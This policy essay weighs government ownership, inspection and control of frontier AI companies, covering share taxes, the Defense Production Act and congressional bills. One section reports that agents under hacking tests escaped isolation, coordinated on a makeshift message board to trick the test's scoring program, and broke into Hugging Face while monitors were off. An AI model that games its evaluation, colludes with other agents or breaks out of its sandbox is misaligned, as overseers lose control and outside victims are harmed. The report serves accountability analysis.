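The government would also need people who can tell whether a model is safe, because officials would have to judge the work even if contractors did it. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* reports that federal salaries are capped at around $250,000, a fraction of what even average AI specialists earn in industry. Nearly two-fifths of the AI Action Plan's recommendations involve the Commerce Department, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National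 AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, but no statute establishes the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Government agencies can also be under pressure to hurry, even though they don't seek profit. In 1986 engineers at a NASA contractor advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, NASA kept to its schedule, and seven astronauts died.

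### What the Hugging Face incident shows

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had turned an internal software store into a message board. One OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about it. OpenAI had monitoring software but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

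OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 joined the attack. Their most common motive was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

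This is strong evidence that a leading company did not control its own models, as Aschenbrenner feared. He had listed autonomous hacking of critical systems among the shocks that could prompt the state to get involved. OpenAI nonetheless remained in charge of its models and testing.

The incident doesn't show that officials would have done better. A state laboratory would have to run similar tests, probably with many of the same researchers and much of the same software. The break-in resulted from weak isolation, missing monitors and a warning that didn't reach people senior enough, and any owner can make these mistakes. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending live anthrax to dozens of other laboratories for years, because its method of killing the spores did not always work.

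A government might well run such tests on more isolated machines, but it might also keep quiet about a failure. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part five days later. The victim of an attack from a classified laboratory might never learn who was responsible.

### Accountability to the public

The simplest argument for public control is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. This matters more as the companies' decisions affect more people who never chose to be their customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington have little say over who gets access to frontier models. That criticism applies to officials as well as executives, and moving the models from companies to government would not give many more people a say.

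Elections also restrain a government only when voters know what it is doing. Aschenbrenner admits the Manhattan Project is a bad example here, since even the vice president did not know about it. He suggests that the Senate confirm the senior officials of an AI project. That would help, but senators would still depend on those officials for information about the models.

A company answers to courts, regulators, customers and journalists. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, and that other states asked it to preserve documents. State prosecutors would find it much harder to investigate a classified federal laboratory. The law still has large gaps. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, neither California's nor New York's law on frontier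 AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Legislators could require such disclosure without the government taking over AI companies.

### Abuse of power by whoever is in charge

Aschenbrenner fears that a company's chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. Employees could not stop him by refusing to cooperate, because AI systems would do most of their work. Aschenbrenner trusts the state more because its courts, constitution and generals' willingness to disobey illegal orders have held up for centuries. But automation would weaken those restraints too, because a president who could give orders to AI systems would need fewer generals to obey him.

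Forethought's note concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Its reasoning has several parts:

- With no competitors at the frontier, fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as somebody secretly training the system to be loyal to him.
- Rival companies sell their best models because they need the revenue. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself, and everyone else would become weaker in comparison.
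- One project would work more closely with the White House than several could, so the government and the AI developer would no longer check each other.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over surveillance and autonomous weapons is a small example of the last point. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse certain uses of its model, whereas the managers of a state laboratory would have had to refuse their own superiors to do the same.

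Having more developers increases the number of people who might try to seize power, but it also gives each of them rivals with comparable systems. For preventing theft, additional developers are mostly a disadvantage, since a spy needs only one careless company to steal from. A single project therefore makes more sense to someone who worries mainly about spies than to someone who worries mainly about tyranny, who has reason to prefer several.

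Forethought calls its conclusion very uncertain. It could be overturned if only a single project could be protected, if regulation failed to stop Western companies racing each other, or if China were unable to speed up in response. Forethought also puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and a reader with a much higher estimate might accept more concentration of power in return for more control. Market rules could reduce that concentration, for example by letting many companies adapt the state's models and compete to sell them. But a government can cancel such rules, whereas a private company has a financial reason to keep selling.

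The note also argues that development costs probably won't force everyone into one project. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit.

Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute rejects partial ownership and profit-sharing as firmly as outright nationalisation. He thinks all three rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competition, and that all three would have officials choose which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He warns that state control of earlier communications technologies endangered free speech as well as innovation. That warning is persuasive because many people use AI to find information and write. He would address AI's harms through broad taxes and general regulation. Those measures would address calls to share the wealth better than they would address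 Aschenbrenner's argument, because competition doesn't give a company the means to resist a foreign intelligence service.

### Safeguards for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the government could run an AGI project safely, and proposes seven safeguards. She takes no position on whether it should run one. The table's right-hand column gives a judgement of what would make a reluctant government keep each safeguard.

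| Safeguard | What it involves | What would bind the government |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Technical staff report dangerous abilities quickly and can contest decisions anonymously | Partly law, since Congress would have to extend whistleblower protection |
| Pauses | Any technical worker can stop a training run, and longer stops need senior approval | Goodwill, unless Congress writes the rules into law |
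| Board | Technical experts approve or reject new models and wider permissions | An act of Congress |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams examine the managers' work and estimate the chance of catastrophe | Goodwill |
| Geopolitics division | Officials track rivals and plan for theft, military threats and an internal power grab | Goodwill |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with a future treaty | Goodwill, plus money from Congress |
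| Automated research plan | The board limits how much authority AI systems have over research | The board, if it has legal power |

Most of the safeguards on the list depend on the people they are meant to restrain. For instance, a plan for dealing with an internal power grab is of little use if the head of the project is the one attempting it.

The board is the main exception. The technical teams would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree, before and after a training run, before staff use the model and before it gets wider access. But a president could appoint compliant members or dismiss stubborn ones. Congress could try to protect members from dismissal, although the Supreme Court has struck down some such protections since 2020.

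The whistleblower rules need changing because present law protects a contractor's employee who reports a danger to the public only if the danger is "substantial and specific", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous at all. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

She accepts that it may become possible to train a far more capable model before anyone can write a convincing safety case for it. A project that kept to her rules would therefore probably have to stop at some point, but a government in a declared race might change the rules instead.

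### Putting inspectors inside the companies

Governments can also gain knowledge and some influence while companies keep the models. The Institute for Progress proposed a version of this in August 2026, a month after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research. It made 23 recommendations, chosen partly because they would be useful even if that research proved less dangerous than the employees feared. Several concern custody and oversight:

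- Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it station staff inside the companies.
- CAISI would draw up thresholds of unacceptable risk in advance, with plans to move researchers and chips to safer work if a company crossed one.
- Intelligence agencies would help companies to catch spies.
- The government would build a small data centre at security level 4 or 5, to which a company could move its most sensitive weights in an emergency.

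These measures are cheap. The $84 million is about 0.01 per cent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026. The Institute cites RAND's estimate that a pilot of the secure data centre would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a larger version up to $345 million. Companies lack such facilities less because of the cost than because Level 5 security slows everyday research, which few companies will accept while their competitors don't.

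The investigation at OpenAI shows that outside inspectors are useful, but that a company that invites them can limit what they examine. METR took no payment and received about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. But OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Its agreement with METR also excluded the question of whether the company's safeguards had worked. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents and to have access to the models and training data. It has documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

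The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it has no legal force. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Its researchers are not certain that even a careful slowdown would do more good than harm, because the government might regulate badly (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). Inspectors can also grow too close to the people they inspect. American aviation regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months.

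Moving a model's weights to the secure data centre would bring the state closest to acquiring the model, because officials would physically hold a company's most valuable property, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. Congress would need to decide beforehand who could order the move, what officials could do with the model, and when the company would get it back.

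## Taking ownership or control of AI companies

Inspection leaves an AI company in charge of its models. A US government that wanted more control could buy shares in the company, take shares as a tax, order the company to supply its AI, or take over the whole business and compensate the owners. A president can do some of these things with existing money and powers. The larger steps need an act of Congress, and the courts might still strike that act down.

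### What the law allows

Buying shares raises the fewest legal problems, because the owners agree to the deal. The Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest stake is in Intel. In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker's stock, using $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave programme, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reports. The government received no board seat. Congress authorised the government's purchases of bank shares in the 2008 financial crisis, but it has not done so for the current purchases, and analysts say some of the deals rest on untested legal authority, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that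 spans more than 40 companies*.

Taking shares as a tax is harder to defend. Congress has wide powers to tax, but the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The legal scholar Ilya Somin considers a demand for half of a company's stock an obvious confiscation, whatever Congress calls it. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) agree in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute. Supporters reply in the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* that a tax need not be in cash. They cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed its oyster beds. The case supports payment in shares but does not resolve the objection to the amount, since Maryland's tax was only a tenth of the packers' empty shells.

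The government can also use the Defense Production Act to compel a company to supply the government. The Act is less clearly useful if officials want a model without the maker's usual restrictions, because the company can reply that it doesn't sell such a product. The Act originally also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953.

The Supreme Court has ruled more clearly on full takeover than on the other routes. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that the army needed the steel and that his powers as president were enough to justify the seizure. Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the court ruled against him by six votes to three. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and in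 1947 it had considered and rejected allowing such seizures to settle strikes. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when he acts against its will.

A president who seized an AI company to beat China without Congress's approval would probably lose in court, though judges might be more willing to allow the seizure if a model were out of control at the time. A takeover that Congress had approved would have a much stronger legal basis. In 1918 Congress let President Woodrow Wilson take over the telephone network, and the government ran it for a year.

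The owners would be entitled to compensation, normally at market value. OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, about three and a half times the annual budget of Berg and Ho's imagined Apollo-sized project. By autumn the company was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so the price could rise by hundreds of billions of dollars while Congress debated the bill.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

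The Department of War came close to using its powers of compulsion against Anthropic in February 2026, when it set a deadline for the company to drop its two conditions on military use of Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove the conditions and to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a category meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, because officials were treating Claude as both a danger and essential to national security.

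Anthropic refused, and the department chose to apply the label rather than compel the company. Huddleston and DeHaven note that the department could simply have cancelled the contract and found another supplier. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. In June the administration was still denying that it had retaliated unlawfully.

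The dispute therefore left open whether the government can use the Act to remove a company's restrictions on its model, but it showed how much the government can harm a company in which it owns no shares. A second example followed in June, when the administration abruptly imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all users.

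### Sanders's tax on AI shares

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to own half of the country's large AI companies. He introduced the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would work like this:

1. The tax applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, is above that level.
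2. A company with other lines of business has 90 days to split off its AI business, and only the AI business pays.
3. That business issues new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury holds half of every class of stock. If the founders have special shares with extra votes, the Treasury gets those too.
4. A seven-member commission votes the shares and puts as many of its representatives on each board as the shares allow.
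5. Congress can spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing.

The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by Senate and House leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Other shareholders could not sue the commissioners' representatives on company boards for putting these goals ahead of profit.

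With half of the votes, the commission could block a proposal that needs a majority, but it could not pass one alone. It would need only one private shareholder to vote with it, so in practice it could often pass the proposals it wanted.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that the tax would reach beyond companies that build chatbots to include Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX. Splitting off these companies' AI businesses could be as disruptive as the tax itself. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* explains that a separated AI business could not belong to a company with other activities. Google's AI researchers, for example, could no longer count on profits from its search advertising.

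### What would happen to a company worth $1 trillion

Suppose a company has a billion shares worth $1,000 each. The table shows what happens if the government takes half the company through a tax, and what happens if it pays for the shares instead.

| | Total shares | Price per share | The public holds | Existing owners hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 billion | $1,000 | Nothing | $1 trillion |
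| The company issues 1 billion new shares to the Treasury as tax | 2 billion | $500 | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Owners hand over half of their shares as tax | 1 billion | $1,000 | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| The Treasury buys 1 billion new shares for $1 trillion | 2 billion | $1,000 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

Under the tax, existing owners lose $500 billion whichever method Congress chooses. With new shares, the loss comes through dilution. An investor who had 10 per cent of the company keeps the same number of shares, but they are now 5 per cent of the total and worth half as much, because the Treasury has paid nothing in and the company is worth no more than before. New shares are more practical because officials deal with one company instead of tracing thousands of shareholders. In the last row, existing owners lose nothing because the company gains $1 trillion in cash.

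The figures are right only if investors value the company the same as before. If they thought its new directors would cut its value by a fifth, the public and the existing owners would each hold a stake worth $400 billion.

A less obvious part of the bill could matter more in the long run. Whenever a taxed company issues shares again, it must give the Treasury an equal number for nothing. Suppose the company, now with 2 billion shares at $500, needs to raise $100 billion. Let *p* be the price that new investors pay. They receive 100/*p* billion shares, and the Treasury receives the same number. The company is then worth $1,100 billion, so

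*p* × (2 + 200/*p*) = 1,100, which gives *p* = 450.

Raising $100 billion reduces the total value of the original owners' shares from $500 billion to $450 billion, while the Treasury's shares rise to $550 billion. The original owners would accept this loss only for very profitable projects, or would borrow instead. The same rule covers shares that companies give their staff, which make up much of many AI researchers' pay.

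Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that 5 per cent of the fund would pay every American more than $1,000 a year. That share would indeed be enough, at $350 billion. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and the private shareholders who own the other half would receive as much as the public. The companies would therefore need to pay out $700 billion a year, nearly as much as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). His office also says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares,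 but the public's half would also lose value, and the payments would shrink.

### Trump's partnership

On 5 June, four days after Sanders announced his proposal, President Trump said he wanted AI companies to give "pieces" of themselves to the public, which would become their partner. He hoped people would like AI better if they shared in its success. Sam Altman of OpenAI had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to a NOTUS report cited in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). *Public ownership of AI?* (Hajdari) reports that when Altman met Sanders in June, he supported the principle of public ownership but not Sanders's figure of 50 per cent.

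| | Sanders | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| How the government gets shares | A compulsory tax | A deal with each company |
| Size | 50 per cent | Not set; OpenAI has suggested 5 per cent |
| Say over the company | Half of the votes, and board seats | Not set; none on the board in the Intel deal |
| Main purpose | Control and income | Income and public support for AI |
| Text | A full bill | None |

The proposed 5 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to CNBC, as quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). If that stake paid out 5 per cent annually, each American would get about $6 a year. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave up a 5 per cent stake, the payment would be about $100 a year. That might be worth having, but it would do little for someone who lost a job to AI.

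The deals might also be less voluntary than they sound. Techdirt's Mike Masnick describes the idea as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that a company that depends on officials for contracts, export licences and power connections cannot bargain with them as it would with an ordinary investor.

Neither plan had come close to taking effect by December 2026. Sanders's bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed only one sponsor in August. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

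Trump was still only considering stakes in AI companies. When TIME asked him in the autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July, a person familiar with the matter had told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reported that Trump said in late November it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, but that no talks had begun. He could go on making such deals one at a time. Turning them into a national fund would need Congress, because a president cannot create one by executive order, according to the Cato analyst Tad DeHaven, cited by Leddy.

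### Three reasons to own an AI company

Some people who favour public ownership want a share of the profits, and others want control over dangerous systems. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) propose nationalising the companies to preserve their capabilities if investors give up on them.

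Some advocates of public ownership argue that frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly worse. The business may therefore fail, they say, even though many people rely on the products. If it does, they want the government to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies. Research would continue in something like a national laboratory, and regional utilities would run the data centres. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and staff would earn civil-service pay.

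The best part of this proposal is its timing, because a failing company is cheap and its owners are willing to sell. The proposed pay is the worst part, since it would probably drive away many of the talented staff whom Schneier and Sanders want to keep. They also weaken their case by stressing that free models are nearly as good as OpenAI's. If so, the public would lose less if OpenAI closed, and the government could hire some of its researchers without buying the company. Investors had not given up on OpenAI by the autumn, when it hoped to raise money at a much higher valuation than in March.

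Few forms of ownership would satisfy all three groups:

| | Shares profits | Controls dangerous systems | Keeps the ability if investors leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent without votes | A little | No | No |
| 50 per cent under Sanders's bill | Yes, if companies pay dividends | Partly | No |
| Full takeover | Yes, after compensation | Yes, if officials can judge the risks | Yes, if the staff stay |
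| Compelled supply | No | No | Only the current model |

The bill forbids Senator Sanders's fund from spending money on insolvent AI firms. That protects taxpayers from a bailout, but it also rules out what Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose. They had already disagreed with the senator's plan in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, although they share his fear of concentrated power.

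The bill's provisions on control have a similar problem. One reason to own half of every AI company would be to make them slow down together, but the bill bars the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival firms. A court could decide that a joint pause was a safety measure rather than competitive conduct, though a company that wanted to keep going would surely sue. Sanders seems to accept that owning shares isn't enough to slow the companies down, since in September he proposed a separate ban on superintelligence (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

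Profit and control can also conflict. If millions of households came to expect $1,000 a year from AI companies, a pause that halved the companies' dividends would cost each household $500. Politicians might find that harder to defend than a pause that hurt only private investors.

### The objections and the replies

Critics on the right most often object that the government can't fairly regulate companies it owns. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* warns that public and private decisions would become impossible to tell apart once Washington was a regulator, customer and shareholder at the same time. Officials decide which chips Nvidia may sell to China, for example, and a government that owned 10 per cent of the company would gain when they approved sales. General Motors is a milder precedent. After the 2009 rescue, while the Treasury was the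 company's controlling shareholder, politicians lobbied over which dealerships and factories would close.

Supporters can reply that the government already has this conflict of interest, because a January 2026 rule gives the Treasury part of the proceeds from some chip sales to China, even though the government owns no Nvidia shares. They can also propose non-voting shares, which would stop officials from running the company. But the government would still gain when the share price rose, so non-voting shares would reduce the conflict without removing it. Norway's oil fund avoids much of the problem by investing only abroad, but DeHaven objects that its money came from oil the state already controlled. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from humanity's collective knowledge. That is a reason to share the wealth, but his bill would pay only Americans,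 although people all over the world wrote the books and code.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, worries more about political control of information. He could "almost support" Sanders's tax as a punishment for executives who had frightened the public with predictions of lost jobs. But he fears that a government that owned and controlled AI companies would use AI to rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Huddleston and DeHaven add that officials might use a shareholding to get user data they could not otherwise obtain.

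Sacks's warning applies much more to Sanders's plan than to a small stake without votes. Sanders would reply that a few executives already decide what these systems tell people, and that his commission would have to publish its votes every three months. Users who distrust one private company can switch to another, but switching would protect them less if the same commission had directors at all of them. However, without owning either company, the administration punished Anthropic and, according to Mint, allegedly lobbied Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Anyone who shares Sacks's fear should also want limits on what the government can do to companies it doesn't own.

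Ownership could also discourage investment. The Center Square quoted analysts who expected Sanders's bill to drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved its legal home but kept its managers in the United States or most of the same shareholders. It could do less about an entrepreneur who started the next company in London. The charge on new shares strengthens this objection, and it would most affect young companies that depend on investors' money. Some supporters would not mind less investment, because Sanders wants the public to have the power to slow AI down, but it would be a serious drawback for anyone who wants the United States to reach AGI before China.

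Huddleston and DeHaven also argue that officials would back the wrong companies, as they might once have backed MySpace or Yahoo. This is a fair criticism of Trump's approach, in which the government chooses its partners, but Sanders's tax would apply to every company above the threshold, so officials would not have to guess which one will succeed.

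## How Congress and the White House have responded

By December 2026, Congress had neither created nor funded the AGI programme that the US-China Commission recommended two years earlier. It came closest with a law ordering the Pentagon to study AGI. Members have proposed helping companies build advanced AI faster, restraining those companies, and banning the most capable systems. The White House has relied mainly on voluntary agreements with the companies, and none of the bodies it has set up is meant to build or own a frontier model.

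### What members said in hearings

In House hearings in 2025, leading Republicans agreed with the Commission that the United States was in a race, but they asked for different remedies. Jay Obernolte of California opened an April hearing about DeepSeek by calling American leadership in AI a national security requirement. He wanted the government and industry to work together on technical standards, because he expected China to set them if they did not (Hendrix and Lennett, *Transcript*, 2025).

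In June, John Moolenaar, the chair of the House Select Committee on China, told another hearing that the leader in AI might determine the future balance of power. That is close to the Commission's starting point, but the measures discussed were tighter controls on chip exports and a ban on Chinese AI in the federal government, according to The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025). Moolenaar has also proposed that companies train all frontier models inside the United States to keep the weights under American jurisdiction, according to the House Select Committee on China, though the companies would still own the weights.

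### Studying AGI

Congress sets military policy every year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), so members attach many other proposals to it. Section 1535 of the NDAA for 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, had proposed a similar body, the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, in July 2025 in the US Senate's *S. 2604* (2025).

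The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services belong to it. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives them these main tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI that is more advanced than any existing system, including AGI
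- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop ways to defend against their use of it
- plan how the Pentagon can adopt advanced AI safely, including how people could override it and how much money, staff and infrastructure it would need

The law treats the Pentagon as a future user of AGI. It does not address whether the government should build or own the technology, though the officers could use their estimate of resources to request money to do so. Their assessment of adversaries could provide evidence that China is racing to build AGI, which Garrison Lovely found missing from the Commission's 2024 report. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the committee's findings, but it may put the most useful intelligence in a classified annex.

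Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the committee will have had much time to work on its findings, which are due by 31 January 2027. They found no public sign by the end of June that it existed, although the law didn't require the Pentagon to announce it. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked for a briefing in March. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. Committees like this one have sometimes spurred the Pentagon to act, but busy officials can also hand the work to subordinates who write whatever satisfies Congress.

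The department's leadership may not be cautious either. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An imperfectly aligned AI system may pursue goals its makers did not intend.

Another part of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027, and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. That threshold would leave a serious gap if the Pentagon ever acquired AGI, because secrecy might limit access to far fewer people.

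Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and would bar companies from releasing a system without taking part. The energy secretary would also have to give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill lists potential nationalisation among them.

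The bill would not nationalise anything, and Congress would need to pass another law to act on the advice. That second law would give a takeover the congressional approval that President Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The bill had not become law by December 2026.

The defence act for 2027 was also unfinished. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, after the Senate had failed to begin debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House bill would have the Pentagon track faults and security incidents in its AI systems. Senators proposed rules, an oversight board and briefings for the Pentagon's purchases of company shares, as Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*. The rules would regulate these purchases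 but not require them. Both chambers' drafts also deal with autonomous weapons. None of these provisions would create an AGI programme, though negotiators were still settling the final text in early December.

### Helping companies go faster

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published their investigation of Chinese open-weight models. Under the heading "Build the American Alternative", they proposed a national initiative to help American developers make open-weight models of their own. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, describes four forms of help:

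1. Developers who qualify would get time on publicly funded computers.
2. They could legally use the answers of American frontier models to train their own.
3. They would share facilities for testing the results.
4. Federal agencies would buy the models, which would give developers a reliable first customer.

The government might also hold competitions like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

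The investigators based the proposal on a commercial problem. In August, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes work to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren notes that OpenRouter has no data on models that companies run on their own machines, so the true share might be higher. It might also be lower, since people who use a service for switching between models are probably more interested than most in finding a cheap one.

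American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token, the small unit of text developers usually charge by. That comparison covers models that customers use over the internet and leaves out the cost of running an open-weight model privately. Airbnb also told the investigators that it could customise closed models less.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner fear a repeat of the problem with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms firms. American carriers bought their equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Uren found the security warnings vague, because any AI system can have faults that are hard to detect. He was more worried that American laboratories would lose on price, and he strongly supported the plan for an alternative.

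The initiative would give the government advanced AI in practice, because officials could run a published model on government machines. It would not give the United States a lead, because China could download the same model. It would not necessarily bring AGI closer either. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to let rivals learn from their best models, and if cheaper products then took their customers, they would have less money for research.

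Users could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model, as they can from a Chinese one. This matters less for government offices that need a dependable model than for the public, because everyone would get the same hacking tools.

The initiative was one of 12 recommendations. Others would ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and from sensitive uses in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Both committee chairs are Republicans, but the open-weight idea has support in both parties. Ro Khanna of California, the top Democrat on the Select Committee, said in August that the country had to lead on open models, according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*.

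Congress has also worked on speeding up construction. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change the federal permit process. The bill would also direct energy regulators to protect households from the cost of supplying data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Senate still had to debate amendments and hold a final vote.

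The GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Chinese companies could, came closer to the priority the Commission wanted. Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded negotiators to drop it from the 2026 defence act, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

A year later, the leaders of both parties in the House wanted chip controls in the 2027 act. Negotiators agreed to include three bills, and the last committee chair whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December:

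- The AI OVERWATCH Act, in its latest reported version, would stop Chinese customers for good from buying the most powerful chips or using them remotely.
- The Chip Security Act would require technology that shows which country an exported chip is in.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips.

Both chambers still had to pass the defence act, and the president had to sign it. These measures would mostly slow China. They would speed up American developers only if chips meant for China went to them instead.

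*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped deliveries of H200s, the most advanced chips it could legally sell there. Even so, the approvals suggest that beating China to AGI was not the administration's overriding priority.

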